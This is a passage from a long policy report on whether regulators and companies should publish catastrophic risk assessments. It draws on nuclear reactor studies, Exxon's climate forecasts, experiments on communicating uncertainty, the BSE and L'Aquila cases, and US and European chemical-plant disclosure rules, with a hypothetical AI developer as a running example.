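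Confidential oversight existed throughout those eight years. But the regulator had written the assessment itself, and until 1970 a single congressional committee had unchallenged control over its supervision. Japan had a similar problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that nuclear governance there before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Confidential reporting is a good substitute for publication only if the regulator is willing to hear bad news.

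By 1973 the AEC had already hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, to lead a new study to estimate probabilities as well as consequences. It circulated a draft of the *Reactor Safety Study* for comment in August 1974. That December, a task force from the AEC's own regulatory staff sent Rasmussen its comments. A group of physicists, chemists and engineers convened by the American Physical Society recalculated some of the draft's estimates of harm. According to *Nuclear reactor safety* in Physics Today, the group used the draft's own figures for radioactive releases and its basic biological references, and calculated substantially greater long-term harm. Much of the difference came from cancers among people living on land that the draft assumed would be too lightly contaminated to evacuate.

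The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, published the final version in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC called the work "soundly based and impressive" and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Critics objected, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about the summary in particular. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

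Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method of Rasmussen's study. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it greatly understated its uncertainty. Some of the study's errors were elementary. During a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, the last four pressure relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air. Rasmussen's team treated the failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that it would have come sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that the same reasoning would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

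They also found that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft, and that the report was "inscrutable", which made it very hard to review properly. The executive summary, by far the most widely read part, described the report badly and understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing any endorsement of the summary. The NRC also stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable, though it wanted the method to be used more widely. It told its staff to send out the study only with the Lewis report and the new statement attached.

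Some critics thought the study's risk estimates were too low, but Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. It also argued that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Critics and defenders therefore agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

Publication was slow to produce a correction, as the NRC did not retreat until more than three years after the final report. But the unpublished update had gone eight years without one, and nothing suggests that one was coming. The later correction was possible because readers had the body of the report as well as the summary. In 2000 the NRC's safety advisers considered a critical study of plant risk by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. In the NRC's *Union of Concerned Scientists Report,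 "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, they noted that the study's author had to work from summary results because the full risk assessments were not available, and they urged the NRC to make public access easier. Outsiders need some of the detail to find mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to publish a summary and withhold the rest for security.

### Warning people in danger

Publication can warn the people at risk while the danger remains. A regulator that learns in confidence of a weak dam can order the owner to repair it, and if the owner does so in time, the people downstream never need to know. But repairs take time, and owners sometimes refuse to make them. Until the dam is repaired, the families below it need to know how high the water would rise and how soon it would reach them, and warning 50,000 households means making that information public.

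People downstream of a dam don't need to know which gate is weakest. The need to prepare is therefore a strong reason to publish the consequences of an accident but a weak reason to publish its causes. Current rules for dams and reactors draw the line between the two in different places. The same reasoning applies to Larkfield's model. Most people can do nothing about the danger, but hospitals and companies that make DNA to order might be able to. They need to know what kind of danger to expect, not how to get past Larkfield's filter.

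A warning can also fail because the analysis behind it is wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues use it as an example of a model failure, because the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat outside the area that ships had been told to avoid, and one of the crew died. Nobody would have published the design of a hydrogen bomb to get a better forecast, so the sensible remedy for that hazard was more reviewers with security clearances and a much larger danger zone.

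### What readers can infer from silence

Publication also puts an author on record. If Larkfield states publicly that its filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, customers can complain when it doesn't. Larkfield's engineers can also complain, since they may know that the statement is false but would probably never see a confidential filing. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers alongside public disclosure and outside evaluation, and each measure is more useful with the others.

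In theory, companies might publish even without a legal duty to do so. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in 1981. In a simple example, five companies sell products with risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on some scale. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers prefer low risk and assume a silent company has the average risk of all the silent companies.

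| Companies still silent | Risk buyers assume | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 10 and 20 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 40, 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody |

In what economists call unraveling, the safest companies publish their risk assessments first. This makes the rest look worse, which pushes the next safest to publish too. Eventually only one company has not published, and everyone can infer that it is the most dangerous.

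Pressure from buyers no longer makes every company publish when buyers can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are 100 companies and half have never tested their products. The 50 that have are spread evenly over five risk levels: 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Those at 10, 20 and 30 still publish. That leaves 20 companies with bad results, averaging 45, among 50 untested ones that average 30. Buyers can infer only that a silent company has an average risk of about 34, so companies at 40 and 50 do better to stay silent and be mistaken for untested ones.

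If every company had to say which tests it had run, without giving the results, buyers could tell companies that had not tested from those withholding results. That could restart unraveling, in which companies disclose their results because buyers would otherwise assume the worst. A regulator that received the results confidentially could ban the worst product, but it could not put the same pressure on the merely bad ones unless it told buyers what it knew. Real assessments also fail to meet the other conditions for unraveling, because proof costs money, some of it would help attackers, and companies sometimes mislead people.

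### Exxon's forecasts

The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, knew a good deal about climate change. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares all the forecasts of global warming found in the company's documents from 1977 to 2003 with the warming that occurred. The 16 forecasts came from seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists produced 12 of the forecasts, mostly with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

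Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's forecasts were accurate, depending on how they are counted. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched independent forecasts of the period. Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is perfect and zero is no better than assuming that the temperature won't change. Exxon's forecasts averaged 67%, while those that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Company scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

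Exxon marked a 1982 climate briefing, whose main forecast scored 82% for accuracy, as proprietary and for authorized company use only. In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about what drives the climate. Journalists uncovered the company's internal memos in 2015.

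Two of the researchers have given expert help to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and support campaigns for divestment, so they are not neutral, but others can check the forecasts against the temperature record. A more important caveat is that the science wasn't secret. Exxon's scientists published some of it, and government and university scientists had reached the same conclusions. Climatologists would have learned little from an earlier release of the memos, but investors and voters would have learned that the company's own experts disagreed with its public position. A regulator holding the memos in confidence could also have seen the contradiction, but would have needed the power and the courage to point it out publicly.

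### What other institutions learn

A private warning is enough when the sender knows who needs it, as with the hole in AI developers' filters. When the lesson is a method that may be useful in other fields, nobody can know who will need it. In 1962, engineers at Bell Labs developed fault trees for the American ballistic missile program. These are diagrams that trace how failures of small parts can combine into a disaster. Other engineers then used them on satellites and reactors, and Rasmussen's team built its study around them. They could use the method without learning about any missile's weaknesses.

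The NRC credits the *Reactor Safety Study* with contributing greatly to the quantitative methods it uses today. The NRC also learned from the study's failures, and when it issued a draft successor in 1989, it ordered a peer review to make sure the methods and conclusions were sound.

But readers may not act on what they learn. Before Rasmussen's study, officials commonly put the chance of a meltdown at one in a million a year for each reactor. The study put it at 1 in 17,000, and traced much of the risk to small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several systems at once. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings. A small leak and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, more than three years after the NRC published the study. Wellock notes that regulation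 came to reflect the study's insights after the accident.

### Would authors write less candidly?

People who write for publication may leave out whatever would embarrass them. The history of Rasmussen's study is good evidence of this. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner and a passionate supporter of nuclear power, resisted any study of the consequences of accidents until the probabilities looked convincing. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he quipped. He also had the staff add a section comparing reactors with cars, airplanes and elevators, which became the executive summary that the NRC later disowned.

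The expectation of publicity distorted the summary, but it did not stop Rasmussen's team from reporting a meltdown risk about 60 times higher than their sponsors expected. Critics could also compare the summary with the rest of the report because both were public. Secrecy had not produced much candor either, since the AEC avoided discussing the alarming update. A reasonable compromise is to let authors argue freely in private drafts, then publish the final reasoning and any serious disagreement that remains. An outside reviewer who sees both versions, as some now do for AI companies, can report whether anything important was dropped before publication.

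Lawyers worry that a published assessment will be used as evidence against its author. Kierans and colleagues reply that good records can reduce liability, and cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear industry. But that research concerned documentation, and a company can keep excellent records without publishing them. Exxon's memos now feature in dozens of lawsuits that accuse the company of deceiving people about what it knew. A cautious lawyer might conclude that nobody should have written the memos, but the accusation would be much harder to make if Exxon had published its forecasts and stood by them.

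The worst outcome would be for companies to stop testing. In the example of the 100 companies, suppose a law forces every company to publish any result it has. If a company publishes nothing, buyers now know only that it hasn't tested, so they assume a risk of 30, and a company that suspects it would score 40 or 50 has a good reason not to test. Courts can remove some of the benefit of not testing. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which an American court held a tugboat's owner negligent for having no working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. By the same logic, a developer can't excuse skipping an obvious test by saying that its competitors skip it too. A legal duty to test is more direct, but a company can meet it with a test too easy to reveal anything, so the law would also have to make companies publish how they tested.

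## Does openness about catastrophic risks raise or lower public trust?

Openness about catastrophic risks may affect different kinds of trust differently. A person can believe a message, have confidence in the institution that issued it, or be willing to follow its advice. Officials who withhold an alarming assessment often say that publishing it would destroy public trust, while campaigners say that hiding it would, but they may be talking about different kinds of trust. Suppose the AI developer Larkfield announces that its model gives novices some help with a dangerous biological task. A hospital manager might believe the finding, think better of Larkfield for admitting it, and still cancel the hospital's contract with the company.

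### Frank and reassuring messages about vaccines

Michael Bang Petersen of Aarhus University in Denmark and colleagues found this kind of split during the COVID-19 pandemic. They ran preregistered experiments, recording their plans in advance, on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, according to the university's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine, while others read a frank account of its good or bad features.

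In a survey experiment by Petersen's team, frank bad news about a vaccine made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Candor about bad news therefore makes it harder for an authority to get people to act right away. Petersen's team still favored candor because authorities will need the public's trust again in the next crisis, though a survey experiment can't show whether the trust lasts that long.

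In a two-stage online experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020, some participants saw a range around the estimated safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine. The range did not reduce their belief in the figures or their intention to take the vaccine. When later results were worse than expected but still within the range, having seen it reduced the loss of confidence in the vaccine.

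People who distrust official advice often complain about missing information. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and 61% felt key information was missing. But people are unreliable judges of why they changed their minds, and the same participants rated a fully transparent message and a one-sided one as equally trustworthy.

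### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

An honest assessment of a catastrophic hazard has to admit considerable uncertainty, which its authors may fear will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with four online experiments involving 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website involving 1,531.

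In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 for the first group, 4.31 for the second and 3.51 for the third. The difference between the first two groups could have been due to chance.

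*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared official texts written to persuade with balanced rewrites that gave risks as well as benefits, stated the uncertainties and described the quality of the evidence. In one trial, 1,959 British adults read about COVID-19 vaccines. In another, 1,034 read about a proposed nuclear power plant.

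The table gives each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The first two rows combine the four online experiments.

| What readers saw | Trust in the information | Trust in its source | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
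| A numerical range (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.15 | −0.03 (no clear effect) | Not measured |
| Uncertainty in words (van der Bles and colleagues) | −0.55 | −0.21 | Not measured |
| Balanced vaccine message (Kerr and colleagues) | +0.08 (no clear effect) | +0.09 (no clear effect) | No clear change in willingness to be vaccinated |
| Balanced nuclear message (Kerr and colleagues) | +0.17 | +0.20 | Less support for the plant |

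The nuclear trial is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Readers trusted the persuasive message less than the balanced one, but supported the plant more after reading it. The researchers could not tell whether the persuasive message had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it. In both trials, balanced messages helped most with readers who were skeptical at the start, whom agencies usually have the most trouble reaching.

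In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found that communicating uncertainty perhaps slightly lowered trust in the number, with no change in trust in its source. Readers ought to rely a little less on a figure they know is uncertain, so this small drop is no argument against giving a range. Older studies were less encouraging. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges suggested honesty and competence to between 25% and 49% of participants, but dishonesty and incompetence to between 8% and 20%.

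These results are a problem for AI developers, who tend to express both risk and uncertainty in words. A rating of "low, with considerable uncertainty" resembles the wording that did worst. Replacing it with numbers may help less than the experiments suggest. The unemployment range was about 5% either way, while an honest range for a catastrophe might run from one in a million to one in a hundred. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled their range, readers judged the figure to be about equally uncertain. Without an explanation, readers may not notice that a very wide range means the developer hardly knows how large the risk is.

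### How often people panic

Officials also withhold warnings because they expect people to panic, an expectation that disaster researchers call a myth. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites detailed case studies and literature reviews that conclude panic is rare. Survivors of fires, earthquakes and hurricanes commonly help each other, although some evacuations are selfish and badly coordinated. Observers also tend to label behavior as panic afterward, even though someone who runs from a building without knowing where the fire is may be acting sensibly.

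Expecting panic can itself put people in danger. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* gives the example of responders at a crowded event hall who withhold a clear fire warning to keep order, leaving people at greater risk from the fire.

Some researchers still use the word "panic". *The manifestation and causes of public panic* describes growing panic in China in the first weeks of COVID-19. But accurate information about the virus was slow to arrive, so the episode is poor evidence that openness causes panic.

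Most of this research concerns people already in an emergency, whereas a risk assessment usually reaches its readers long before one. A more realistic worry than panic is that people will take precautions that are reasonable individually but cause problems when everyone takes them. If a million families buy extra antibiotics after reading a pandemic assessment, for example, pharmacies will run out. A health ministry could deal with that by arranging supplies before it publishes, which might justify a delay of some weeks but not permanent secrecy.

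### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. For the next ten years ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people.

Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE reported in 2000. According to *Whitehall condemned over BSE*, the inquiry accepted that the government had not lied, because it sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote. But ministers and officials had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry judged that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what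 the government said about risk.

Ministers could have said that they thought the risk was remote but might be wrong, and explained what they were doing in case they were. That would have been just as sincere and much easier to defend in 1996, though it might have cost beef farmers a great deal of money in 1990. We can't know how much trust a franker government would have kept once people began to die, but the inquiry's judgment is consistent with the experiments on vague reassurance.

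Just Food reported that the Food Standards Agency, a new regulator, responded by promising never again to withhold vital information on food safety risks. But the government later decided to hold its inquiries into foot-and-mouth disease, another cattle epidemic, in private. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of the earlier inquiry, told Just Food that this decision dismayed him.

### The L'Aquila trial

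Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when the government's commission on major risks met there on March 31, 2009. A local laboratory technician had alarmed people by predicting a large earthquake from radon measurements. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not consider a swarm of tremors a good sign. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 308 people.

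Relatives said that some of the dead would normally have left their houses after a tremor, as local families had long done, but had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court cleared the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

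Italian prosecutors objected to the commission's reassurance of residents, though many scientists abroad thought that Italy was punishing seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The commission could have truthfully told residents that a large earthquake was unlikely that week, that nobody could rule one out, and that many of the city's buildings would not survive it. That would have left people free to sleep outside.

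The residents of L'Aquila had trusted the authorities and followed their advice, so more public trust is not always better. The trial may also have taught scientists who fear prosecution for speaking carelessly to say nothing in public, or to warn about everything.

### O'Neill's objection

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that transparency does not make anyone trustworthy. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and an institution can publish a great deal while still deceiving people. People who know that the public will read everything they write may write evasively. Publishing too many documents can also make it harder for readers to work out whom to believe. O'Neill argued that people need a way to check claims and question whoever makes them.

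A recent American case supports her. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state that vaccines have no link to autism. In November 2025 it changed its website to say that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The new text appears to admit uncertainty, but it is misleading because, as Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* notes, no rigorous evidence points to a link. According to LISAvienna, a Viennese life sciences organization, European researchers tested the change on Americans and found that it reduced trust in the CDC and increased support for typical strategies of science denial, such as quoting studies selectively.

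The experiments on balanced messages also only partly answer O'Neill. Kerr and colleagues found that readers noticed which nuclear message was more balanced and more open about uncertainty. But the researchers wrote the balanced message honestly and did not test whether readers could tell it from a dishonest imitation. A company could copy the style, admit a few minor weaknesses and leave out its worst result.

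Publication lets other people check an assessment, as critics did when they compared the misleading summary of Rasmussen's reactor study with the rest of the report. Where the evidence is too dangerous to publish, an outside reviewer who has seen it can do some of that checking. A successful disclosure may lower trust, and a good one should lower people's trust in Larkfield if its filter is poor.

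### Repeated warnings

Some officials worry more about the public losing interest than about panic. If an agency warns about the same disaster every year and it never happens, people may stop listening. If the true chance is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without the disaster, even if every warning was correct.

Those 20 quiet years should change a careful reader's mind only slightly. Someone who started out giving a 50% chance that the agency was right and a 50% chance that there was no danger at all should still give the agency a 45% chance of being right. Most people don't do this calculation, and they may conclude much sooner that the agency had raised a false alarm.

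Some evidence suggests that false alarms do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. But most readers of a risk assessment don't have to act on it, unlike people who get a tornado warning and must take shelter immediately. The risk that people will start ignoring warnings is therefore a reason to limit calls for action, not to publish fewer assessments. A developer that issues a risk report every few months can keep the routine ones low-key and say prominently when a rating has changed and why. Astronomers do something similar with asteroids, since later observations rule out most of the impacts they first thought possible.

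### From health agencies to AI companies

Very few experiments have tested how people react when an AI company admits that its product could contribute to a catastrophe. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) noted that researchers had neglected even the broader relationship between the risks people see in AI and their trust in the industry. Most recent disclosure experiments test other kinds of disclosure. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that people who disclose that they used AI for a task lose trust. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labeling content as AI-made led people to see it as less accurate but had limited effects otherwise. Larkfield cannot use either result to predict what will happen if it publishes its study.

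Another experiment, which asked people to judge descriptions of AI companies, is slightly more relevant. Clear explanations of the technology and a willingness to act on public feedback were among the factors that raised trust most. But explaining how a product works is much easier than admitting that it might help someone make a weapon.

Companies also start with less goodwill than a health service. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults in which 43% said that the AI industry's proposed regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% that they mainly protected the public. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, and that fewer trusted businesses to use it responsibly. People this suspicious may read a frank risk report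 as advertising or lobbying. But balanced messages about vaccines and nuclear power got the best response from skeptical readers. Those messages named no source, so the trials can't show whether the effect would hold if the message came from a company.

A company may also gain little by being the first to disclose risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, finds that most do not publicly acknowledge any. Those that do get little credit and may invite criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. If so, buyers put little pressure on companies to publish, and a legal duty may be needed to make disclosure common enough that no company is punished for it.

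These hazards differ most in how soon people discover that a reassurance was false. It took six days in L'Aquila and about ten years with BSE. If a company dismisses a catastrophic risk of one in a thousand per year, there is a 95% chance that no disaster will prove it wrong in the next 50 years. Fear of later losing public trust therefore gives the company much less reason to be honest than it gives a health ministry.

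## What do regulators publish about worst-case accidents at chemical plants, reactors and dams?

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and dams all have assessments of the worst accidents that could happen there. An estimate of how far a toxic cloud or a flood would travel helps families plan their escape, but it may also help an attacker choose a target. Regulators have handled this conflict differently in each field.

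| Hazard | What the public can get | Restricted material | Who can see the restricted material |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants | Whether an address is in a danger zone, and much of a plant's safety plan | Worst-case distances and the number of people within them | Anyone, on paper, for a limited number of plants |
| EU chemical plants | Main types of accident, possible effects and what to do | Details that could help an attacker | Officials and, in France, some neighbors |
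| US reactors | Accident studies and evacuation advice | Security plans and weaknesses | People with a need to know who pass a background check |
| US dams | Hazard ratings, and flood maps for many dams | Other flood maps and details of weaknesses | Emergency managers, and some people who sign a confidentiality agreement |

### Worst-case scenarios at American chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Congress responded with laws on chemical accidents, including a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act that led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set up its Risk Management Program. Any plant that holds more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable substances must send EPA a plan covering its past accidents, safety measures and emergency arrangements. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) counted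 11,510 such plants in 2023.

Each plan also includes a worst-case release scenario. For a toxic gas, the plant assumes that its largest vessel or pipe releases all its contents within 10 minutes, in light wind and stable air that keep the cloud concentrated. It may count on safeguards that need no power or operator, such as a containment wall, but not on alarms or shutoff valves. It then calculates how far the gas would travel before becoming too dilute to cause serious harm, draws a circle with that radius and counts the residents inside.

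If the distance is 6 miles, the circle covers about 113 square miles. At 1,000 people per square mile, the plant would report about 113,000 people within it. A real cloud would drift in one direction and reach only some of them. The plan also doesn't give the probability of the accident, so a plant with a large worst case may be much safer than one with a small worst case and careless managers.

### The dispute over posting the scenarios online

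EPA intended to put all the plans on the internet in searchable form. The FBI learned of this in December 1997 and objected, the head of its domestic terrorism section told Congress (Burnham 1999, *Potential Effects of Electronic Dissemination of Chemical "Worst Case Senarios" Data*). His main example was a plot by four members of the Ku Klux Klan to bomb a tank of hydrogen sulfide at a refinery near Dallas. They were willing to kill hundreds of people to distract the police from a robbery, but they had chosen the refinery without help from a federal database.

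In late 1998, EPA dropped the idea of posting casualty figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Won’t Post Chemical Casualty Data on Internet*. But anyone could still have requested the database under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it. At a February 1999 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios* (1999), Congressman Fred Upton warned of a road map for terrorists. Congressman Sherrod Brown answered that the plans left out tank locations, security systems and ways to cause a release. Both had a point, since the data would have helped someone choose among thousands of plants but not work out how to attack one.

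MapCruzin's *RTK or Left-To-Wonder?*, a reposted article from the time, reports that a consultancy working for an EPA advisory group estimated that posting the plans on the internet would make an attack seven times as likely as releasing them only on paper. Nobody knew how likely an attack was to begin with, so the added risk could have been negligible or large.

In August 1999 Congress exempted the worst-case data from information requests for at least a year. It also ordered the government to assess the risks and benefits of disclosure and then write rules for access. The Department of Justice and EPA issued those rules in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000). The Justice Department had found that posting the data would increase the risk of attack because it would put distances, populations and nearby landmarks in one place.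 EPA had found that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly.

The EPA based its view on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factories' routine emissions. Factories the press had named as the worst polluters later cut their emissions more than others did. Industry critics objected that worst-case releases, unlike routine emissions, are hypothetical, and that factories had other reasons to cut pollution.

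The two agencies admitted that they could not estimate how many deaths either policy would prevent or cause. They restricted the data because a deliberate chemical release could be much larger than an accidental one, and because posting the data would create a danger immediately, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer. The timing argument was reasonable in 2000, but it is a poor reason to keep the restriction for more than 25 years.

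### Reading rooms

The government still has to keep paper copies of the scenarios in at least 50 reading rooms, according to the eCFR's *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information*. Visitors must show photo identification and may take notes but not make copies. EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) limits each visitor to the scenarios for 10 plants a month, anywhere in the country. Visitors may also see the scenarios for every plant that could affect the area where they live or work.

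At the limit of 10 plans a month, one person would need about 96 years to read all 11,510, but a hundred people could do it in a year. The limit therefore seriously hinders a lone attacker but not a hostile government.

The reading-room system also hinders people who live near the plants. EPA now concedes that even large states have few reading rooms, generally far from the communities at risk. An online system shows whether an address might be in a danger zone but not which plant is responsible, so people must ask an official.

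State and local officials can see all the scenarios for their work. They may also tell residents the distances and populations in them, as long as they do not hand over the restricted sections of the plan or EPA's database. Much of this depends on local emergency planning committees. A 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so in perhaps a third of places a resident who asks may get no answer.

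### The accidents at West and Crosby

In April 2013 a fertilizer store exploded in West, Texas. The explosion killed 15 people, injured more than 200 and destroyed over 150 buildings, including three schools, according to The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*. Most of the dead were emergency responders. The store had filed a plan for its ammonia, but the program did not cover ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded. Anyone who had read the plan in a reading room would have learned about the danger from the ammonia but not from the ammonium nitrate.

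State and county officials did have records of the ammonium nitrate, but the following year the Texas attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state could withhold such records from the public under an antiterrorism law. He suggested that residents ask the plants themselves.

That approach caused problems for residents near Houston in August 2017. Flooding from Hurricane Harvey cut the power at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, which needed refrigeration to keep its organic peroxides from catching fire. Officials evacuated about 200 people from within a mile and a half of the plant. The company warned that a fire was coming but at first declined to publish a full list of its chemicals, partly on security grounds. Twenty-one people, including police officers, sought medical care after breathing the fumes.

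Arkema's plan described a release of sulfur dioxide that could affect 1.1 million people up to 23 miles away. This was of no use to people driving through smoke from burning peroxides. A list of the chemicals about to burn would have helped the police and doctors a good deal. An attacker would have gained little from it, because the plant was already going to catch fire. The security case for withholding this kind of information is very weak once an accident has begun.

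### The American rules since 2017

After the explosion in West, Texas, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety. The review led to a January 2017 rule that required plants to give chemical hazard information within 45 days to anyone who asked. The Trump administration repealed that requirement in 2019, arguing that combining separate pieces of public information would reveal more about a plant's weaknesses.

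In 2024 EPA restored the right to ask plants for information, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. It chose six miles because 90% of worst-case distances for toxic releases are no longer than that. The rule is least helpful to people who live more than six miles from a plant but within its worst-case distance, which can happen near plants in the other 10%, such as Arkema's. Plants would have to disclose their chemicals, accident history, emergency arrangements and certain safety recommendations they had declined, but they would not have to disclose worst-case distances. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that these duties do not begin until May 2027.

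EPA also opened a website, the Public Data Tool, with a map and most of the unrestricted information. It took the site down in 2025, and EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still listed it as offline in July 2026.

In February 2026, EPA proposed to end the plants' duty to answer requests and to bring the website back in a reduced form. It would list each plant's chemicals, accidents and emergency contacts, but without a map, and people could search only by county or plant name. The declined safety recommendations would no longer be available. EPA also asked for comments on taking the website down permanently. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

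The proposed changes to public access would save plants about $12.7 million a year, roughly 5% of what EPA expects the whole proposal to save. EPA acknowledges it knows of no new data linking public access to crime or deliberate releases. Removing the map may not keep the information from attackers, because Coming Clean, a campaign group, directs people to unofficial websites that hold general information about the plants. The removal would most affect residents who don't know these websites exist.

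EPA has extended the deadline for another set of worst-case plans, which cover chemical spills into rivers and coastal waters. Plants now have until June 2030 to submit them instead of June 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026).

### Europe's Seveso III Directive

The European Union puts more of the burden of informing people on governments and companies. Its main law on chemical accidents is named after Seveso, an Italian town near a plant that released dioxin in 1976. The current version, Seveso III, has applied since 2015. Every site it covers must have information permanently available online about its dangerous substances, how neighbors will be told of an accident and what they should do. Sites with larger quantities of these substances must add a summary of the main types of accident and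 their possible effects. People who could be affected by these larger sites must also receive safety instructions at least every five years, without having to ask.

Anyone may request a larger site's full safety report and its list of substances. Authorities can withhold parts for reasons such as public security or commercial confidentiality, but they must provide an edited report that still describes the general hazards and possible effects. US residents have no equivalent right to take home a copy of a site's worst-case scenario.

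France has used the security exception more since June 2015, when a man murdered his employer and drove a van into gas cylinders at a factory in Saint-Quentin-Fallavier. He was a delivery driver who already had access to the site, so published safety reports probably did not help him. In 2017 the French government still told officials to sort information about such sites into three groups: what anyone could read, what people with a legitimate interest could read under supervision, and what only officials could read.

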